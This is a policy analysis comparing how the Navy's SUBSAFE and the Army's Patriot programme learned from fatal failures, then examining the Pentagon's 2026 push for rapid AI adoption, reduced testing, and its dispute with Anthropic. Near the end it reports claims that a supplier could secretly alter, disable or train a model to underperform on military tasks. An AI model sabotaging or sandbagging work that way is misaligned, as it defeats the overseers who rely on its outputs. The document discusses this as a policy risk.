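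The Navy also took years to apply the criteria to the whole fleet. The Scorpion was still at sea without certification five years after the Thresher sank. The lag was therefore more than five years, and closer to seven if counted from the joint failures that the Navy knew about by 1961. The depth limit reduced the danger in the meantime.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies where friendly aircraft are easier to mistake for threats.

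In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looks back on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on Army air defence. His early studies suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules coped badly with ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised units not to use that mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The Army was delighted with the system, and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this reliance on automation, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

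The first shootdown came at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq. (British documents date it 22 March because they use Greenwich Mean Time.) A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, which show how several weaknesses combined:

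1. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft.
2. The battery sent an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery was able to query in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but did not have the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used.
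3. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them to recognise general threats more than false alarms. They followed the rules for self-defence and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

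If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew's approval was a weak safeguard because they had little information beyond what the software used. Their training had also taught them to trust automated systems too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

Air operations continued. "We cannot afford a pause," a US Air Force general told CNN, as PBS (2003) reported. Patriot commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready. This was supposed to give commanders a second look at each target.

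On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. They were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach. With no ballistic missile to find, it hit a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004).

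Hurried corrections need testing too. Commanders changed their procedure within just ten days, but the change left the underlying problem in place and added a new one, because an order that sounded like preparation now worked as an order to fire.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

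### What the inquiries recommended and what the Army changed

The RAF board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF equipment failed and closer coordination of airspace. The commander who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of IFF failure. In May 2004, 14 months after the shootdown, the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations. Britain could fix its own aircraft, but it depended on the US Army to change Patriot's software and training.

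The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and at least eight of the interceptions worked. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. By Hawley's count, these were two of only 11 engagements. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate could account for a large share of the engagements.

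The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions over Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for air-defence systems to share data better and for repairs to Mode 4.

An Army board of inquiry recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director, who had not destroyed the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Such a reprimand also adds to the fear of blame.

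In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question prompted an Army Research Laboratory investigation led by Hawley. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system could be wrong, adding oversight of decisions to fire, and using incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the software's classifications.

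But in 2017 he judged that the Army had only partly absorbed the lessons about training. It had mostly added material to old courses without making them much longer, and under its personnel rules, operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Hawley had predicted the original failure, so he may be inclined to see it continuing, and he gives no count of these incidents, but he had watched the system from inside the Army for decades.

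### The four steps compared

Both services had noticed problems before anyone died, but the warnings did not change the decisions that mattered. Crews had reported close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, and Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a proper fix. The Portsmouth yard had not sent the Bureau its test results for the Thresher or for the submarine Skipjack, on which it rejected more than a fifth of the joints. Hawley's 1992 paper was not published until 2005. When he gave it to the Army's investigators after the shootdowns, one told him it had predicted everything that happened.

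Investigators explained the Tornado shootdown better than the loss of the Thresher. The RAF board had wreckage, recorded flight data and witnesses from both countries, while the Thresher lay in pieces under about 8,500 feet of water. SUBSAFE was still the more successful correction, so its success did not depend on a precise explanation. Uncertainty may even have helped, because the Navy could not just replace one bad part and had to address everything that might plausibly have flooded the submarine or kept it from surfacing.

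The Navy also changed the conditions for sending any submarine to sea and eventually gave independent officials the power to refuse, while the Army left its personnel system largely as it was. Both cases involved an emergency restriction, but the court linked the depth limit to a reassessment of each submarine, which gave the Navy a reason to finish the work. In 2017, Patriot's authority to fire was still restricted, and training was inadequate in Hawley's view.

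The two services also differed in who bore the risk. Submarine designers and senior managers routinely go on sea trials, so they share the danger with the crew. A Patriot crew that fires by mistake endangers aircrew who usually belong to another service or another country. The Patriot crew may not know what it has hit, and Hawley doubts that the crew in the second shootdown knew.

The Navy also struggled to keep and spread the lesson. In 1963 the court criticised Portsmouth for treating some specifications as goals instead of requirements. Reviews in the mid-1980s found the same attitude returning across the submarine programme, along with complacency after years of success. This time the Navy found the problem through audits and smaller incidents, without losing a submarine. It had set up an independent safety office in 1985, and it now holds annual training in which staff listen to a recording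 of a submarine's hull collapsing. Submarine officials wrote the history *USS Thresher Lest We Forget*, published on NavSource, because so few people who remembered the loss were still around.

Other agencies learned more slowly. According to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), NASA began studying SUBSAFE closely in the second half of 2002, almost 40 years after the programme started. The space shuttle Columbia broke up a few months later. Hawley saw the Army's programmes for Patriot's successors repeating an old mistake by leaving most evaluation until it was too late to change the design.

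### Rules for parts and rules for models

SUBSAFE benefits from stable hardware. A sound pipe joint changes slowly, so a signed test result stays useful for years. AI models change much more often, and the Pentagon now wants the newest ones in use within 30 days of their public release. Re-entry control also depends on a repair to one valve leaving the rest of the submarine unchanged. Retraining a model can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the original fault, so engineers would have to retest the whole model.

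If a new model arrives every 30 days, showing that each one has an error rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials, or 100 a day, indefinitely. Software can easily run that many on stored images, but exercises involving crews and aircraft are too slow.

Several parts of SUBSAFE would still work for AI. The programme never depended on fixed rules. The Navy changed its criteria 37 times in 11 years and has since adapted the programme to submarines with computerised steering. A similar boundary could cover software that helps to choose targets but not software that drafts letters. Test records could apply to one version of a model and expire when the supplier changes it. An official outside the programme could have the power to keep the old version in use until the new one passes. Units would then sometimes work with a model a few months out of date.

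The technical standards are harder to transfer to AI. Engineers can specify how much pressure a joint must withstand, and the RAF board could examine Patriot's classification criteria and conclude that they should have been tighter for Iraq. But a neural network usually has no readable list of criteria to tighten.

Temporary limits on use avoid this difficulty because they do not require anyone to understand the fault. The Navy restricted its submarines' depth before it had any explanation for the loss. A commander could similarly confine a new targeting model to areas without civilians until it has built up a record there. The limit would need a clear condition for lifting it, and someone other than the programme manager would need to decide when the model has met that condition.

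## The Pentagon's 2026 order to speed up AI

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed a six-page memorandum ordering his department to adopt AI faster. It covers tools ranging from office chatbots to software that helps manage battles. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* notes that this was the department's third such strategy in about four years.

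Hegseth wrote in the Department of War memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either risk or define alignment, a term AI researchers use to mean that a model does what its developers and users intend. The claim is easier to accept for a chatbot that drafts letters than for a targeting system, but the memorandum does not distinguish between them.

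### Deadlines, waivers and money

The memorandum set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it can move.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, help to plan campaigns and manage strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations of war against opponents that use AI |
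| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
| Project Grant | Deterring rivals through changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

Each project has a single leader, who must demonstrate progress to two of Hegseth's most senior officials every month. The first users had six months, until July 2026, to demonstrate each system. Every service, combatant command and defence agency also had to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same pattern. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) ranks these projects by speed and impact.

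The CDAO must also arrange for suppliers' latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when buying models. By comparison, Forecast International says Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret work.

A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law, so it can waive the department's own rules but not a test that Congress requires. The memorandum lists security approvals, testing, certification, contracting and hiring rules among the "blockers" the board is meant to remove, and it directs officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". It sets no expiry date for waivers and does not require anyone to check the results. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University's law school told WashingtonExec (2026) that it also does not mention compensating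 controls, which are safeguards that replace a waived one.

Finally, the CDAO must measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions. Decisions about what to fund and what to drop will rest mainly on these figures. Military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

Together, these rules give a project leader who must deliver a monthly report a strong reason to ask the board for a waiver, while nothing in the memorandum gives anyone a comparable reason to ask for more testing.

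### Learning from use

The memorandum also describes how the department expects to learn, through "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". Operators would get AI early and report problems within days, and developers would then update it faster than an enemy can adapt. Many software companies work this way, releasing a change to some of their users, watching the results and reversing it if it does harm.

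Some of the detailed orders would help the military learn from failures. Programme managers must design systems so that another firm can replace a component without the original contractor's help, which makes a faulty model easier to remove. An official who refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, so investigators may get the logs they need more easily. But an article in Lawfare argues that military institutions weaken, and sometimes invert, the feedback that shapes AI adoption elsewhere. For example, unhappy customers complain to companies, but military units rarely hear from the civilians they harm.

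The theory fits GenAI.mil well. Suppose each of 1.5 million users asks one question a day, and a model makes a certain kind of error once in every 1,000 answers. That is 1,500 errors a day. Even if users report only 1% of them, staff get 15 reports a day and can spot the pattern quickly.

A targeting tool that a headquarters uses 50 times a day is a harder case. With the same error rate, and with users reporting half of the errors, staff receive one report every 40 days on average. If the department replaces the model every 30 days, it will retire nearly half of all versions before anyone reports an error. Collecting five reports would take about 200 days, during which the department would use about seven versions. Staff who did not know which version each report concerned could easily take the errors for unrelated mishaps.

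The 30-day rule only limits the delay after a supplier releases a new model, so it does not itself require a new model every month. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, change every few months. A department with several suppliers could still receive a new one every month.

### When the explanation comes too late

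Suppose the department replaces its model every 30 days and needs 60 days to explain a fault. If users notice a failure in the first model on day 10, engineers explain it on day 70. By then the third model is in use, and the department retired the first 40 days earlier.

Someone then has to check whether the fault survived both replacements. If each new model has a 70% chance of keeping a given fault, the chance that the explanation still applies is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If new models arrived every 90 days, only two-thirds of investigations would see a replacement before they finished, and the chance would rise to 80%. The 70% is only an illustration, but at any figure below 100%, slower replacement makes it more likely that the explanation will still apply.

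Replacing a model quickly may also remove faults that nobody has explained or even noticed, because new models are usually more capable than old ones. This is a good argument for the 30-day rule. But a commander cannot tell from better average performance whether a particular fault is gone, and the new model may have faults that the old one lacked.

Engineers can keep much of what an investigation taught them by turning the failure into a test. If a model labelled a food warehouse as an ammunition depot, they can save the picture and test every later model on it, which takes very little time. Explanations of faults outside the model, such as those in data, training, procedures or equipment, also stay valid when the model changes. For example, the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was missing communications equipment, a problem that new software would not have fixed.

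This approach only works if someone stores the tests, records which version each report is about and reruns the tests before each replacement. The memorandum orders the CDAO to set criteria for experiments but does not assign these tasks to anyone. GAO found separately that the department's policies did not require staff to collect lessons from its AI purchases.

### What the metrics record

Usage figures partly reflect quality. Kane and Chaudhry point out that troops bypass systems they do not trust. A tool that often fails visibly will therefore lose users and, under the memorandum, money. But if users accept wrong answers because of automation bias, usage stays high. A strike that results from a mislabelled building still adds one use of the system, and perhaps one destroyed target, to the figures.

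The metrics may also discourage caution. A project leader who pauses a system to investigate a fault will have to show lower usage and slower deployment in the next monthly report, while one who keeps quiet loses nothing unless someone else discovers the fault. According to Argyris, incentives like this lead subordinates to withhold information from their superiors.

The usage figures for GenAI.mil look impressive. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that about 43% of the department's staff were using commercial AI tools by June 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that AI can cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Another official said that his team had used AI to write its best report in five years. Neither official gave an error rate, and Rogelberg notes that the quality of the work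 is still in doubt. Congress uses the reports it receives to oversee the department, so a false statement in one could do more harm than one in an ordinary letter.

The memorandum leaves the CDAO to define "mission impact" and "cycle time", so it could adopt better measures without a new order. It could include the learning lag in cycle time. It could also rank projects by how many known faults remain uncorrected.

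### The staff who would do the learning

Responsible AI is the Pentagon's programme to make AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful. The department started it partly to speed up adoption, reasoning that people are more likely to use systems they trust. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) is the most detailed public account of the programme's condition. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The officials thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

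In 2023 the department authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that it had filled three of them by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. The central office provides guidance, training and tools, and the services and agencies are supposed to apply the safeguards themselves, so the three staff are not responsible for examining all 378 systems.

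Coordination between them also lapsed. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, according to what officials told the auditors, the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff were busy with other work, such as a toolkit for generative AI. The council has been the main forum for coordination since May 2021. Officials from four parts of the department said they had run into problems during those months that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, struggled to find out what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure. The council now meets again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and the auditors warned that it could lapse again.

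A 2022 plan divided the Responsible AI programme into 64 lines of effort. The CDAO's records showed 29 of them, or 45%, still unfinished in April 2026. One CDAO branch intends to gather and share lessons from across the department, which would address the last of the four steps of learning. In October 2026, GAO still described this as a plan.

The auditors also asked ten parts of the department, including the four largest services, about one AI system each. EconoTimes gives the main results:

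- Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the principles of Responsible AI.
- Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to do so.

The sample is too small to draw conclusions about all 378 systems, and each respondent chose only one example. But it shows that an oversight body can formally exist without anyone knowing whether the outputs will be checked. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force reported that suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and algorithms. Both problems make failures harder to explain.

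Most of these weaknesses predate the Hegseth memorandum. The survey ended in August 2025, and the council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office. The memorandum increased the demand on a system already short of people. General staff cuts caused some of the shortage. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) reports that the department shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, more than a tenth of the total, and that GAO found little analysis of the effects before or after the cuts.

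Progress on the shortage has been slow. In December 2023 GAO recommended that the department define and identify its AI workforce. The department expected to finish one of the necessary steps in March 2027, more than three years later. It has also agreed to GAO's two new recommendations to give the council a charter and address the shortage of Responsible AI staff, but both remained open in late October 2026.

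The CDAO also lost some of its independence in August 2025, when the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. That official also runs the Barrier Removal Board and receives the monthly reports on speed, so the Responsible AI staff work for the person responsible for speeding up AI adoption. The Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, assigns schedules, standards and audits to separate offices. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, defended the change in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it had let the office move much more quickly and concentrate on delivering AI. He may well be right about delivery, but he does not say who has the authority to make the Under Secretary wait.

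### Cuts to the independent testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could provide an outside check. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half and gave it seven days to comply, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. Kane and Chaudhry add that it has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

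Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, expects fewer testers and shorter deadlines to lower standards. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she said testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than four contracts for frontier models allowed. She contrasted the rush with the rigorous testing the department had developed since the 1980s.

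Testers' workload has also grown. In May 2026 the department raised the number of AI suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight. Some mainly sell chips or cloud services, but if only four release a new model every three months, testers have to examine 16 models a year, each for several uses. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that the Pentagon lacks the capacity to test independently at this scale and relies on suppliers' own test results. Their main evidence is about staffing, so it does not show how well any particular model works.

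### New instructions from the president and Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration policy with four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". The requirement to deploy within a month appears only in Hegseth's memorandum, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to NSPM-11. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

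NSPM-11 nevertheless contains more about testing than Hegseth's memorandum does. It gave the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The methods may stay classified, so the public may not learn whether officials met the deadline. NSPM-11 also calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it, but does not name an office to carry out the tests.

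It also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and fixing failures of AI systems, and recovering from them. This is close to the first three steps of learning. But the term does not appear in any of the published orders, so no agency has received a public instruction to do it. A classified annex may contain one.

Congress had already tried to increase both speed and scrutiny in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*, the act accelerates security approvals and provides for a sandbox (a protected environment for testing AI), a cross-office team to evaluate models, and a committee to assign accountability for oversight. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that the department had set up none of the three, although all the deadlines had passed. Another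 section ordered a review of how the department secures its AI systems, due on 31 August, as the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted. That review should identify security gaps, but a secure model can still give wrong answers.

### The missing results

The first demonstrations of the seven projects were due in July 2026. GenAI.mil was already in wide use, and the department had announced Agent Network on 25 June, so Kane and Chaudhry were too sweeping when they wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes a system whose agents continuously scan intelligence and turn it into options for commanders. The title of Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*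 (2026) indicates that some of those options are targets.

But the launch announcement does not include figures on how often Agent Network proposes a wrong target or how often commanders reject its options, and no results from the demonstrations appear to have been made public by early December 2026. The department has good reason to hide weaknesses from its enemies, but it could still give the results to Congress in secret, or publish the number of faults it found and corrected without describing them. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether failures are speeding up improvement, as the memorandum promised.

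### Were the old rules a danger?

Hegseth defends the policy by arguing that delay also puts troops at risk. In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters, he said the department would now treat barriers to testing, contracting and security approval as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

There is good evidence for this, at least for security approval. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the policy but agree that the department was long overdue in removing its own barriers. They cite a 2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported an approval time under six months. Officers who should have been able to rely on another office's approval often had to repeat the whole review. Slow approval also delays corrections, so speeding it up can shorten the learning lag. GovCIO Media reports that the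 department is testing AI agents on some of the paperwork. But waivers may achieve less than Hegseth hopes. CSET found that reforms had barely changed the first half of the approval process, and that this half takes new suppliers the most time.

Other defenders think the existing safeguards are good enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the Trump administration has kept human oversight and accountability rules that guard against catastrophe. Its examples of AI use are drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks and predicting when aircraft need maintenance. Moving fast is sensible in these cases because a person can check a contract before signing it and a mechanic can inspect the part. The examples do not show that the same pace is safe for targeting.

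*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law paper from George Washington University, disputes Hegseth's assumption that the department must trade oversight for speed. It argues that his memorandum turns oversight from a minimum standard into something officials can negotiate away. The paper also criticises Hegseth's new definition of Responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. He told the CDAO to make "objectivity" a main criterion for buying models, but the paper objects that contracting officers have no way to measure it. The "any lawful use" terms in new contracts also shift responsibility for managing risks to the government, while the department is losing the staff who could judge when a waiver is safe.

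Kane and Chaudhry propose a way to keep most of the speed. They distinguish security approval, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, from capability evaluation, which examines whether it does what the supplier claims and how it fails. They would let frequently updated models onto networks with provisional security approval and continuous monitoring, but would never waive an independent capability evaluation. In their view, a model should not help choose targets until its accuracy has been demonstrated against that of human analysts. They would also make testing capacity a Pace-Setting Project, with its own budget and monthly reports on results such as the number of engineers hired.

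The Barrier Removal Board could apply the same distinction without a new law. It could waive a second security review of software that another service has already approved, since little information would be lost, but keep tests of whether a targeting model works, since the department needs the results. If the board waived such a test in an emergency, it could give the waiver an expiry date and, as the Navy did with its depth limit, restrict use until the testing was done.

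## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and competition among AI suppliers

In February 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from military work because it refused to permit two uses of them. Anthropic had been a favoured supplier until then. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that it was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks. The dispute did not start with a failure of Claude in military use. It is relevant to whether armed forces can learn from AI's failures because Anthropic had told the Pentagon that the model was not fit for certain tasks, and other suppliers saw that it was then banned.

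### From a usage policy to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's contracts included a usage policy that listed what customers may not do with the model. The policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI attacks people without a human making the decision. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret clearance under these terms after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

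That autumn the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy required all the department's AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" term.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's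 products. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months.

The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March and relied on two laws. The same day, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract talks: "I think we are very close here."

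### The reasons on each side

The government's first argument is about authority. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would also have to remember which models they could use for each task.

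Its second argument is about security. In a memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and might disable Claude or secretly alter it before or during a military operation. AI News (2026) reported that government lawyers also argued in court that Anthropic could switch Claude off or send harmful updates if the company disapproved of a mission. According to Lawfare, officials also feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed guardrails into its products.

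Anthropic's main argument was that Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei told officials that it could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and partly on legal grounds. The government can buy data such as browsing histories and records of people's movements without a warrant, and AI can combine this data into a profile of each person. Amodei thought that existing law did not account for this. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that the company also offered to do research and development on autonomous weapons.

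Anthropic also denied having the power Michael described. In its brief, the company said it has no back door or remote switch and cannot see or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It also argued that a company planning sabotage would have signed the contract without objecting.

The two main arguments are compatible. A government can believe a supplier's warning that a model is unreliable and still insist on making the decision itself. But "lawful" is a weak standard here. Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Anthropic's restrictions were not a strong safeguard either, because the company could not enforce them technically or see whether the military was following them.

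The security argument is weak on remote sabotage, because in the California case the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models. The argument is stronger for the period before delivery, when a supplier could train a model to refuse certain tasks or do them badly. Anthropic replies that the government tests every model before using it. But the Pentagon has cut its independent testing staff, and a customer that cannot test thoroughly has to trust its supplier. The same problem arises with every AI company, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

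### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the statute. A few days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had threatened to compel it to keep supplying Claude, and the court considered that threat inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage. The court also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

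The federal appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges out of decisions about how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Space War reported that she had said at the May hearing she saw no evidence to support the designation.

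Because the rulings concern different laws, the Pentagon's ban remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

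### How suppliers compete on safety terms

A supplier can insist on a restriction only if the customer would lose more by leaving than by accepting it. Let *r* be what the customer loses by accepting the restriction, *q* the quality it loses by moving to a rival with no restrictions, and *k* what it loses in the switch itself. The customer stays as long as *r < q + k*. If *r* is 5, *q* is 2 and *k* is 6, the customer accepts the restriction, because 5 is less than 8. If the customer prepares a second supplier in advance and *k* falls to 2, the loss from leaving falls to 4, and the supplier has to drop the restriction or lose the contract.

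In February *k* was high. Claude was the only frontier model approved for classified work, and sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected replacing it to take three months or longer. But *r* was also high. Anthropic notes in its brief that the government never claimed to want Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so what the government stood to lose by accepting the limits was almost entirely the principle that a supplier should not set them.

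Competitors made it easier for the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic. According to Built In, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their guardrails for government users on unclassified systems. Warren's letter cites agreements that xAI and OpenAI reached in February for classified work. On 1 May the Pentagon announced a wider group. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle joined the list a few hours after the announcement, and that some companies were still finalising their contracts. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for data at the more sensitive level above it.

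The eight companies do not supply eight interchangeable models, because the list includes sellers of chips and cloud services, as well as Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July.

All eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use", which is essentially the standard Anthropic refused. The Pentagon has not published the contracts, so it is unclear whether any company negotiated exceptions. Warren complained that the Pentagon had not given Congress the details either. She asked whether all eight had the same terms and whether any had received narrower language that the Pentagon never offered Anthropic. OpenAI published an account of its agreement on 28 February, and Warren asked whether the wording had changed by May. The companies' general usage policies are not reliable evidence of the contract terms, because Anthropic's policy for the military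 differed from its commercial one, and other suppliers' policies may too.

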